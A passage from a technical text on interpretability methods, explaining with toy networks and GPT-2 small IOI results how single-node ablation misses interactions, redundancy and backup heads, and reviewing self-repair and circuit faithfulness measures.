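Suppose nodes *A*, *B* and *C* each copy the same input bit, and the network outputs the value that at least two of them hold. The claimed circuit is *A* alone. The table shows this network with a base input of 1 and a source input of 0. It also shows the 3*x* + 2 network, where the *x* terms in *B* and *C* cancel, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 4.

| Nodes replaced | Output of the vote | Output of the 3*x* + 2 network |
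|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 5 |
| *B* | 1 | 8 |
| *C* | 1 | 2 |
| *B* and *C* | 0 | 5 |

In the vote, *B* and *C* each have a node effect of zero on every pair of inputs, yet replacing both reverses the answer whenever the inputs differ. Testing one node at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither influences the output. In the 3*x* + 2 network, replacing either one alone changes the output, but replacing both does not, so a joint test would miss their influence.

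How much that leak matters depends on the claim. If we treat *B* and *C* as a single node that always supplies 2, the circuit claim is correct. But editing or removing only one of them will change the answers.

The vote is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who each throw a rock at a bottle at once. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Mueller recommends also running the reverse test, which activates a component in a run where it is normally inactive. The next table shows what each test reveals when several nodes copy the same bit.

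| Output is 1 if | All nodes at 1, one set to 0 | All nodes at 0, one set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| every node is 1 (AND) | output changes | no change |
| any node is 1 (OR) | no change | output changes |
| at least two of three are 1 | no change | no change |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that, in the AND case, a search that only restores single nodes in a corrupted run can miss one or both of the two nodes. Gupta and colleagues' procedure covers both directions because it draws the base and the source at random from the same dataset, so every input can take either role. It would therefore detect the two rocks, which form an OR, but not the vote, where a single node is outnumbered in both directions.

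It is unclear how often real networks contain such votes. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference. Even then, node effect can miss these components. Suppose each of the three nodes adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, or subtracts 2 when we replace it. Replacing one node lowers the log-odds from 6 to 2 and the probability from 99.8% to 88%, so the answer stays the same. Normalised KL divergence registers the shift, but only as 0.02. Replacing two nodes lowers the log-odds to −2 and changes the answer.

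### Splitting a joint effect into parts

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for what single-node tests leave out. Let Δ(*S*) be the fall in some output measure, such as the score of the right answer, when we replace all the nodes in a set *S* together. Then

Δ(*S*) = Σ Δ(*V*) + Σ *I*(*T*),

where the first sum covers every single node *V* in *S*, and the second covers every subset *T* of two or more nodes. *I*(*T*) is the interaction effect of that subset. For two nodes it is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

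*I*(*B*, *C*) = Δ(*B*, *C*) − Δ(*B*) − Δ(*C*).

The interaction among three nodes is their joint effect minus the three single effects and the three pair interactions. Larger subsets follow the same pattern. The formula holds for any network and any output measure, because each interaction is defined as what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the terms for all smaller subsets.

In the vote with base 1 and source 0, all three single effects are 0. Replacing any two nodes lowers the output by 1, so each of the three pairs has an interaction of 1. Replacing all three also lowers the output by 1, so the three-way interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. The total effect is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, all from interactions.

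The 3*x* + 2 network has no interactions in its numerical output. Replacing *B* raises the output by 3, replacing *C* lowers it by 3, and the two add up to the joint effect of 0. But if we measure the output by node effect, each single effect is 1, the joint effect is 0, and the interaction is −2. This interaction comes entirely from the scoring, which ignores the direction of a change. A threshold can also create an interaction between nodes whose shifts simply add up. With a tolerance of 0.05, two nodes that each shift the output by 0.03 in the same direction score 0 separately and 1 together.

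A set of *k* nodes has 2ᵏ − *k* − 1 possible interactions. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit form 6,903 pairs of heads and about 3 × 10³⁵ subsets in total. Finding the sum of all the interactions takes only one more run per pair of inputs. This sum is the joint effect minus the single effects, and it is hard to work out which nodes are responsible for it.

If only a few nodes interact, a researcher can find them without testing every pair. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) simulated 64 components with only four nonzero effects, two of which were interactions between pairs. Testing every pair would have taken 2,016 measurements. Erramilli instead changed many components at once in varying combinations and solved for the few effects that fit the results, which took 64 to 72 measurements. Nobody knows in advance whether interactions in a trained model are that sparse, so Erramilli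 checks each estimate on combinations not used in the fit.

### When interactions vanish

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure how much a single node interacts with the rest of the model. They insert the node's source activation into the base run, as an interchange intervention does, and then insert its base activation into the source run. If the node makes the same difference to the output in both, the interaction is zero. There are two ways to guarantee this:

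- Either the node's activation or everything that bypasses the node is the same on both inputs.
- The later layers respond to the two changes additively, as a linear function does.

Otherwise, the interaction is at most the product of the size of the change in the node, the size of the change in what bypasses it, and the greatest curvature of the later computation. Similar inputs should therefore produce small interactions. This is consistent with measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their effects in each direction. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the inputs differ in one word, 0.92 on IOI sentences with the names swapped, and 0.51 on IOI sentences paired with ones containing three different names. For the last pairing, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. Gupta and colleagues drew their source sentences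 at random, so interactions probably affected their GPT-2 scores at least as much.

Compiled models have far fewer interactions. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench code repository, the interaction between a node and the rest of the model was below 0.00001 for every node and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where replacing the node changed the output. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most contributions simply add up. These figures don't directly measure interactions between pairs of nodes, but the same separation should make those rare too. A single-node test that works well on compiled models has therefore not been tested on much of what makes real models difficult.

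The choice of nodes also matters. Erramilli compiled programs that detect the letter A followed by B. An additive model described the computation perfectly when the variables included the finished detector. It explained about half of the variation in the same network when the only variables were the previous and the current letter, and a perfect fit then required the product of the two.

### Joint effects in GPT-2 small

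Interactions between nodes in GPT-2 small can be as large as the effects of replacing single nodes, and they can be positive or negative. The table gives the fall in the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, measured in logits (the raw scores the model gives to tokens). A negative number means the replacement strengthened that preference. The studies used different sentences and replacement activations, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

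| Replaced together | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs 1 and 2, choosing a later year | 0.89 | 1.11 | +0.22 |
| Eleven heads that copy names, IOI | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |
| Three name-copying heads and two that oppose them, IOI | −1.97 | −0.14 | +1.83 |
| Heads 5.5 and 8.6, IOI | 2.30 | 1.79 | −0.50 |
| The 26 circuit heads and the other 118, IOI | 6.19 | 3.68 | −2.52 |

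In the first row, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The two MLPs partly do the same work, so each matters more once the other is replaced.

The eleven name-copying heads from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) include several that matter mainly after others have failed. Their joint effect is almost twice the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive. This supports redundancy as an explanation for the low node effects inside the IOI circuit, although the experiment measured the margin between the names, not the number of changed answers.

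Erramilli measured the interaction in the third row. Two heads in the circuit suppress whichever name the name-copying heads promote. Replacing only these two raises the margin by 2.27 because nothing then counteracts the promotion. Most of that gain disappears when the name-copying heads are replaced as well, because there is little promotion left to suppress.

Heads 5.5 (layer 5, head 5) and 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) have a negative interaction because head 8.6 uses information from head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name. Replacing either head disrupts this process, so replacing the other as well adds less damage than replacing it alone would.

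In the last row, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of attention heads on 1,000 IOI sentences with those from sentences that had the same wording but three different names. Replacing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than with the 26 heads on 860 of the 1,000 sentences.

The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Replacing them lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by about 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced, so they help the model in the first case and push it towards the wrong name in the second. One possible reason is that replacing all the heads gives them information about a sentence with other names, so they no longer favour either of the original names. When only the circuit is replaced, the other heads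 still respond to the original sentence.

This result contradicts the claim that the other heads are irrelevant more clearly than their individual node effects do, since those barely exceed the model's error rate. But 118 small effects could add up to 1.44, so the result doesn't show that the 1.44 comes from interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues list the effect of every head inside the circuit. Those 26 single effects add up to 5.66, while the joint effect is 4.75, so interactions inside the circuit reduce the total by about 0.9.

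Whether a single-node test misses a head also depends on the experimental set-up. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that single-head tests barely detect heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11, although these heads make sizeable contributions in pairs. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 4.11 had the seventh-largest single effect of all 144 heads. The two studies used different replacement activations, which may explain the disagreement.

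### Joint ablation in the InterpBench networks

Gupta and colleagues ablated all the non-circuit nodes together in each of the 16 main SIIT networks, once by setting them to their means and once by setting them to zero. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the highest effect of any one of those nodes under mean ablation.

| Task | Highest single effect, mean | Accuracy, all replaced by means | Accuracy, all replaced by zeros |
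|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's (case 3) | 0.09 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Open minus closed tokens (case 4) | 0.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Return the input (case 8) | 0.01 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Repeat tokens incrementally (case 26) | 0.00 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Abbreviate tokens (case 29) | 0.00 | 74.1% | 89.1% |
| Ratio of vowels to consonants (case 34) | 0.00 | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates (case 19) | 0.00 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
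| Reverse words (case 37) | 0.00 | 83.7% | 54.8% |
| Extract unique tokens (case 21) | 0.04 | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| Odd or even word length (case 33) | 0.00 | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Alternate capitals (case 35) | 0.00 | 91.5% | 98.9% |
| Rare, common or frequent (case 18) | 0.01 | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| Detect a trend (case 13) | 0.00 | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| Count words by length (case 11) | 0.00 | 96.7% | 88.7% |
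| Detect spam (case 20) | 0.00 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Classify emojis (case 36) | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

Mean ablation of all the non-circuit nodes leaves accuracy unchanged in cases 20 and 36, and keeps it above 90% in half of the 14 classification networks. In others, it does much more damage than the single-node scores would predict. In case 26, ablating any single non-circuit node changes fewer than 0.5% of answers, yet ablating them all makes 35.9% of answers wrong. For each of these errors to also occur when some single node is ablated, the network would need at least 72 non-circuit nodes. With at most four heads and one MLP per layer, that would take 15 layers, which is implausible for such a simple task. Most of the errors must therefore occur only when several nodes are ablated together.

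Case 3 has the worst result, with no output within 0.05 of the right answer. Judging by its accuracy at the looser tolerances, more than half of the outputs are off by between 0.1 and 0.25. Shifts that are too small to count on their own could together produce errors of this size. The compiled program has two layers, so the trained network probably has eight non-circuit nodes. Eight shifts of 0.02 in the same direction would add up to 0.16.

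These results have several possible causes. The non-circuit nodes may carry information about the input that the network uses only when enough of them agree, as in the vote. They may each make a small contribution that matters only in total. Or the joint ablation itself may disrupt the circuit. Gupta and colleagues warn that replacing many nodes at once can easily push activations outside their normal range. Cases 8 and 26 are slight evidence for one of the first two explanations. Their accuracy is almost the same whether or not the ablation keeps the nodes' constant parts, so the loss probably comes from the parts that vary with the input.

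A joint interchange intervention would be a better test. It takes all the replacement activations from the same source input, so they are consistent with each other, and it matches the kind of intervention used in training. Gupta and colleagues report no such result for these 16 networks, so the cause remains unknown.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran this test on ten of the networks added to InterpBench later. For each of 100 test inputs, they replaced all activations outside the known circuit with those from another input, using three such source inputs in turn. The networks still gave their original answers in 97.3% to 100% of cases. This result is reassuring for those ten networks, but none of them is among the 16 in the table.

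A poor result in a joint test can also reflect a change in the circuit's own inputs, which Geng and colleagues call "context distortion". The circuit's nodes still compute, but the residual stream they read from now contains many replaced signals. To see whether this matters, they took 100 pairs of equally large circuits in which the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better score on the usual measure. Restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. Because they searched for restorations that would work, the result shows that distortion can cause such errors but doesn't measure how often it does.

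### Training against combinations of nodes

SIIT may have allowed some of the joint effects in the 16 main networks. For each pair of inputs, its strictness loss intervenes on only one non-circuit node and leaves the others at their normal activations. Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculated that two non-circuit heads could then "take turns" helping the network. Both might duplicate the work of the circuit's head, and a later MLP could compare the results and ignore the one that differs. Because training never replaces both non-circuit heads at once, the MLP could always discard the wrong result.

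This training would rule out the simple vote, because the IIT loss requires the output to change when we replace *A*, but *B* and *C* outvote it. A slightly larger network can satisfy all three losses and still fail a joint test. In this example, the program returns 1 if two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are both 1. The circuit nodes are *A*₁ = *x*₁ and *A*₂ = *x*₂. Two non-circuit nodes, *B* and *C*, each hold the program's output. The network outputs 1 only when *A*₁ and *A*₂ are both 1, or when *A*₁ and *A*₂ are both 0 while *B* and *C* are both 1. The table uses the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 1).

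| Nodes replaced | *A*₁, *A*₂ | *B*, *C* | Network's output | Output according to the circuit claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *A*₁ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *A*₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *B* | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *C* | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *B* and *C* | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network also passes every single-node test on all other pairs of inputs. In a normal run, *B* and *C* are both 1 only if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are both 1 too, and changing one node can't produce the combination that triggers the wrong answer. Training would neither favour this odd network nor rule it out.

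Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore changed the sampling. Each time they evaluate the strictness loss, they select each non-circuit node with probability one half and replace all the selected nodes together. Any two of these nodes are both replaced a quarter of the time, which penalises the network in the table. Exactly one of the two is replaced half the time, so the method still penalises nodes whose contributions cancel, like *B* and *C* in the 3*x* + 2 network.

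Training still rarely replaces large combinations of nodes. It replaces all non-circuit nodes together in one evaluation out of 256 when there are eight of them, and in about one in a million when there are 20. The revised loss is therefore good at preventing small groups of nodes from compensating for each other, but it hardly ever trains the network on the state that a full joint ablation creates.

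The ten networks that Geng and colleagues tested are among the later ones trained with this sampling. Their high agreement fits the idea that the sampling helps, but doesn't prove it, because the later networks also differ in their tasks and other training settings, and the poor results for the earlier networks come from mean and zero ablation. Running the joint interchange test on the 16 main networks would remove the difference in replacement activations, and would need only one more intervened run per pair of inputs than the single-node tests. Retraining some of these networks with only the sampling changed would then show how much the sampling contributes.

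## Backup components that act only when the circuit is damaged

Ablating the nodes outside a circuit, whether one at a time or all together, leaves the circuit intact. Neither test can therefore detect a backup component, a node that has little effect while the circuit works but takes over when we remove a circuit node.

### A backup that passes both tests

Suppose a network should return its input *x*, which is either 1 or −1. Three nodes, *P*, *B* and *D*, each copy the input. The network outputs *P*'s value unless that value is 0, in which case it outputs *B*'s. It never uses *D*. The claimed circuit is *P* alone. The table shows the output for a base input of 1, first with the chosen nodes set to zero and then with their activations taken from the source input −1.

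| Nodes changed | Output with zeros | Output with source activations |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| *B* | 1 | 1 |
| *D* | 1 | 1 |
| *B* and *D* | 1 | 1 |
| *P* | 1 | −1 |
| *P* and *D* | 1 | −1 |
| *P* and *B* | 0 | −1 |

Removing *B* and *D* together changes nothing, because *P* still supplies the answer. Removing *B* has an effect only if *P* is removed too. The vote among three copies was easier to detect, because replacing both of its non-circuit nodes reversed the answer.

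Interchange interventions never reveal *B*. They give *P* a value of −1, which is wrong but not 0, so the network still uses *P*. *B* and *D* therefore both have zero node effect for every pair of inputs, and a joint interchange doesn't separate them either. All three SIIT losses would also be zero for this network, so strict training doesn't rule out such a backup.

### What scores from the intact model leave undetermined

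Gong and colleagues, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a large class of scores has this blind spot. Their example is a network that adds the vector

[*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*] *w*

to its logits. Here *w* is a fixed vector that changes the answer probabilities, and *b* is the activation of the backup. The number *q* is 1 while a "primary set" of nodes is present and 0 after we remove that set. A second node, *n*, does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant.

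In the intact model, *b* and *n* both have an activation of 1. Because the factor 1 − *q* is 0, slightly changing or removing either node does not affect the output. Any score that depends only on a node's activation, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of ablating it alone is therefore the same for both nodes. Such scores include the usual gradient-based estimates and single-node ablation.

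The nodes differ once the primary set is removed. Then *q* is 0 and the backup *b* supplies all of *w*, so the output does not change. Removing *b* as well takes *w* away, while removing *n* still changes nothing.

### Measuring a node after removing part of the circuit

Gong and colleagues turn this difference into a score, which they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher first has to supply the primary set, *S*. The procedure is then:

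1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate one candidate node and measure how much the logits change.
3. Restore the candidate, ablate all of *S* together and record the new logits.
4. Ablate the candidate as well and measure how much the logits change from those in step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

The result is how much the candidate's effect grows. The subtraction matters because a node with a large effect in both states is important but not a backup. A dormant backup gets a positive score, and an irrelevant node gets zero.

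Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its original probability. For a small change to the intact model, this variance is about twice the KL divergence from the model's original output. The score can therefore be computed without a correct label, and it includes changes among wrong answers.

Growth combines all the interactions between the candidate and the nodes in *S* without measuring them one by one. Scoring 141 candidate heads takes 284 runs per prompt, about twice as many as the ordinary single-node test.

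### The backups in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues divided the eleven name-copying heads in GPT-2 small into three name movers and eight backups. Gong and colleagues used this division as a known answer to test against. In the intact model, the logit for the right name is 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. The table shows how much of that margin disappears when Gong and colleagues set heads to zero.

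| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backups worsens the result by 0.30 while the name movers are present, but by a further 1.02 once the name movers have been removed. The backups therefore have some effect in the intact model, but testing them only there greatly understates their importance.

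Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 other heads by several scores and checked how well each ranking picked out the eight backups. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
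| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

An AUC of 0.941 still leaves many false positives when only eight of 141 heads are backups. Four of the eight heads with the highest growth are known backups, as are six of the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may also help compensate, since Wang and colleagues' list may be incomplete.

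The ranking depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those similar to the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by their removal, and used the 16 closest matches as the primary set. When these sets were removed instead of the name movers, the average AUC fell to 0.40. Removing four unrelated heads along with the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

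Growth also works with other replacement activations, with an AUC of 0.974 for averages and 0.961 for resampled activations. However, this resampling differs from the interchange interventions used to measure node effect. Gong and colleagues drew one activation for each head, from any word position in any sentence, and used it for every prompt. This probably removes the information about the name more often than it substitutes a wrong name, so the backups might respond differently to an interchange between matching positions.

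The intact model does contain clues to which heads are backups. On average, the backup heads attend to the right name 5.8 times as much as other heads do, and ranking heads by that attention alone gives an AUC of 0.96. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores based on the three quantities listed above. But to use this clue, a researcher must already know what a name mover does.

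Outside IOI, the evidence is much weaker, and growth is a poor guide to which individual heads compensate. Gong and colleagues removed other groups of heads and measured each remaining head's contribution to the repair by freezing that head at its original output and recording the further loss. Growth and this loss were positively correlated in 11 of 12 experiments, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

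### Earlier findings on self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads and found that other heads took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a larger model and found that later layers compensated, which they named the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of a single task. They replaced the activations of individual heads in several models and compared how much each head had directly added to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell. If a head had added 0.5 and the logit fell by only 0.2, later parts of the model had made up the other 0.3.

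One study found self-repair in many heads, mostly in later layers, but it was rarely complete. The amount of repair also varied a lot from one token to the next, and sometimes ablating a head raised the correct token's logit. A simple rule, such as later layers restoring 70% of what was lost, therefore does not fit the data.

Some of this repair comes from normalisation rather than backup components. In Pythia-1B, heads in the last layer also showed self-repair, although no head or MLP comes after them. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as rough because the individual values were so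 noisy.

Normalisation doesn't explain the IOI backups, though. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their original values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This smaller drop can be mistaken for a repair of 0.7.

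### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this cancelling neuron. On their account, a later component already responds to the one we remove, usually by opposing it, and ablation removes that opposition rather than switching on something new.

An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They paired inputs with opposite answers and set the activation of an important component to

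*a*(λ) = *m* − λΔ/2,

where *m* is the midpoint between its activations on the two inputs and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. At λ = 1 the component keeps its original activation, and at λ = −1 it takes the partner's, as in an interchange intervention. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two inputs. At each step they measured how much a later component supported the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

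*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with a negative slope γ is called a counterweight. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an "own" value of about −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the margin of the right answer by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at λ = 0. Someone comparing only these two states would see its contribution improve by 0.40 and might call this repair, even though the neuron lowers the margin in both.

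Across four models that judged statements as true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the response at three values of λ also predicted it at two values in between, though a slightly curved line predicted it better. The results therefore support a smooth, nearly proportional response over a sudden switch, but not an exactly linear one.

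Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, changing the signal in two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which suppresses whichever name the model is about to predict, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 did not measurably respond.

This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues, who present head 10.6 as a typical dormant backup. Its direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove all three name movers. But the interventions differ. Moving between the activations for two IOI sentences changes which name the name movers promote but preserves whatever the activations have in common. Setting a head to zero removes that common part too. A backup that responds to a missing name rather than a wrong one would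 react only to the second intervention, like *B* in the toy network.

A negative slope means only that a head helps more, or harms less, as the earlier signal weakens. A backup head does this too, so the slope doesn't show that the head originally opposed the right answer. Gong and colleagues' measurements of what the heads write directly to the output help to distinguish these possibilities.

| Heads | Contribution to the margin, intact | After removing the name movers | Change |
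|---|---|---|---|
| three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.5 |
| eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.1 |
| the other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.2 |

The backups as a group already supported the right name, and their gain adds to that support. The other 133 heads account for slightly more of the compensation than the backups do. On net they had opposed the right name, and about two thirds of their gain comes from losing that opposition. Head 10.7 is among them, so counterweights plausibly explain much of their share of the compensation.

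Gong and colleagues' results agree with the counterweight account rather than with a switch. They reduced the name movers' output to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, and the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, in almost equal steps. The compensation in GPT-2 small is therefore real, but it grows gradually, and calling these heads "dormant" exaggerates how inactive they are in the intact model.

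### OR gates and priority

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes backups as inputs to an OR gate, where a later node needs only one of several inputs. This explains why methods that search for circuits by removing connections often find only some of these inputs. If removing an input causes no change, the search discards it. The last remaining input is then essential, so the search keeps it. Which input is kept depends on the order of the search.

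In the IOI circuit, the OR gates found in this study almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups. The AND gates, where the later node needs every input, usually joined heads with different functions.

But an OR gate treats its inputs alike, whereas *P* in the toy network has priority over *B*. Philosophers call this preemption. In the earlier example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle, preemption occurs if one rock arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would still have broken without that throw, even though that throw caused it to break.

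*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by holding some later components at their original activations while replacing an earlier one, so the later components can't compensate. Similarly, if we stipulate that the second rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives without the first throw. In the IOI circuit, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 without this step and the backups had 0.74. With it, the name movers had 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups' 0.74 also shows how much their dormancy depends on the replacement activations, which here came from sentences where a third name took the place of the repeated one.

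Holding components fixed restores the importance of the name movers, but it doesn't identify their backups. It also gave mixed results in a circuit search by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, whose method learns which heads to replace together. They tested the method on five tasks in three models, and fixing all eligible later heads made the circuits worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored circuits by how much of the behaviour disappears when they replace the circuit's activations. With one standard setting per model, the method scored 0.65, compared with 0.64 for ranking heads by their separate effects. A ranking that ignores interactions may therefore still find a circuit that is almost as good, even though interactions can badly distort an individual head's score.

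### Whether a backup belongs to the circuit

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component is irrelevant or "important yet compensated for" when the model perfectly repairs the damage from removing it. The same question of relevance applies to the backup components that make the repair, and the answer depends on what the circuit claim is about.

If the claim is about how the model normally produces its answers, a perfectly dormant backup does not belong in the circuit. In the toy network, *P* determines the output on every input, so *B*'s node effect of zero is correct. Rushing and Nanda also give a reason to be wary of adding nodes to a circuit based on how they act under ablation. Ablation can create artificial states that the model was never trained to handle. If any reaction to such a state qualified a node for the circuit, the circuit could grow to include much of the model for reasons unrelated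 to the task.

But the backups matter to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour or predict the effect of deleting some heads. Deleting the three name movers from GPT-2 small removes only 11% of its margin, which nobody could predict from a circuit that left out the backups. Wang and colleagues required their circuit to respond to the loss of its parts as the full model does, which they call completeness, and they included the eight backups among its 26 heads.

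In the OR-gate analysis, the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs only one input to each OR gate, while the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs all of them. Both can be correct descriptions of the same network because they are defined by different criteria.

However, completeness doesn't settle which heads are backups, because adding heads that don't act as backups can also make a circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues compared the effect of removing the name movers from the full model with the effect of removing them from a circuit when the rest of the model was ablated. The two effects differed by 0.47 logits for a circuit without backups and by 0.30 for the published circuit. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth to the circuit without backups reduced the gap to 0.24. Adding the eight with the largest effect after the name movers' removal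 reduced it to 0.18, although only one of those eight is a known backup.

The distinction between normal operation and damage is also less clear in a language model than in the toy network. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names in more general text, even when the model is intact. One could leave them out of a claim about IOI sentences, but a claim about how GPT-2 small copies names in general would have to include them.

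A claim about damage also has to state which nodes fail and what replaces their activations, because a node is a backup only in relation to particular other nodes. In the toy network, *B* is essential when *P* is set to zero but has no influence when *P* is given the wrong value.

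## Tests that cover what the two measures leave out

A poor circuit can pass both node effect and normalised KL divergence, because they test only the nodes outside it.

### What a clean pass leaves open

The two measures penalise a circuit for leaving out too many nodes but not for including too many. The easiest way to pass is to include every node, which leaves no non-circuit nodes to test. Less blatantly, a researcher might keep moving failing nodes into the circuit until the rest score close to zero. For example, adding the first MLP in GPT-2 small to the IOI circuit would remove the worst score from the non-circuit nodes, but it would teach us nothing more about what this MLP does.

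Neither measure checks the steps inside the circuit. If a network computes *a* + *b* + *c* by adding *b* and *c* first, but the claimed circuit adds *a* and *b* first, the non-circuit nodes can still score zero. Finding the mistake requires intervening on the circuit nodes.

Treating a whole head or MLP layer as one unit can hide influence too. Here is another version of the 3*x* + 2 network, in which the circuit node *A* reads from a non-circuit node *N*:

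*N* = *x*, *A* = 3*x* + *N*, output = *A* − *N* + 2.

Replacing *N* changes *A* and the subtracted term by the same amount, so *N* has a node effect of zero for every pair of inputs. But the output changes if we replace only the value that *A* receives from *N*, because the effects of *N*'s two connections cancel only when we replace both together. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, replacing *A* gives 17 instead of 14, which shows that something is wrong but not that *N* is responsible.

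Attention heads allow many such effects. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values determine what it copies from them. An earlier node may affect only one of the three. A head's output is also a vector, and later nodes may read different directions of it for different purposes.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much it matters whether a circuit is defined by its nodes or its connections. They searched five Pythia language models for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, using inputs with tokens of different frequencies, and identified the connections shared by the circuits for every kind of input. With only those connections intact, the models' accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same nodes raised it to between 0.51 and 0.99. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest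 model and 0.85 in the largest, where most of the accuracy measured with whole nodes came from connections outside the shared set.

### Faithfulness

The usual test of a whole circuit is faithfulness, which uses a joint ablation of everything outside it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues pair it with a measure of the opposite intervention, which they call "kill". Let *Y*(*S*) be the average margin between the right and the wrong answer when we replace the activations of all nodes in *S*. Then

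faithfulness = (*Y*(outside) − *Y*(all)) / (*Y*(none) − *Y*(all)),

kill = (*Y*(none) − *Y*(circuit)) / (*Y*(none) − *Y*(all)).

Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour the circuit can produce without the other nodes, and kill measures how much the intact model depends on the circuit. In the earlier experiment on the IOI circuit, replacing the outside heads lowered the margin by 1.44, replacing the circuit's heads lowered it by 4.75, and replacing all heads lowered it by 3.68. Faithfulness is therefore 0.61 and kill is 1.29. The circuit is clearly necessary, but it preserves only about three fifths of the margin with these replacements.

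A circuit that contains every node still scores exactly 1 on both measures, so it passes trivially. Vaidyanathan and colleagues address this by scoring circuits of many sizes, all built from the same ranking of nodes, and giving more weight to the smaller ones.

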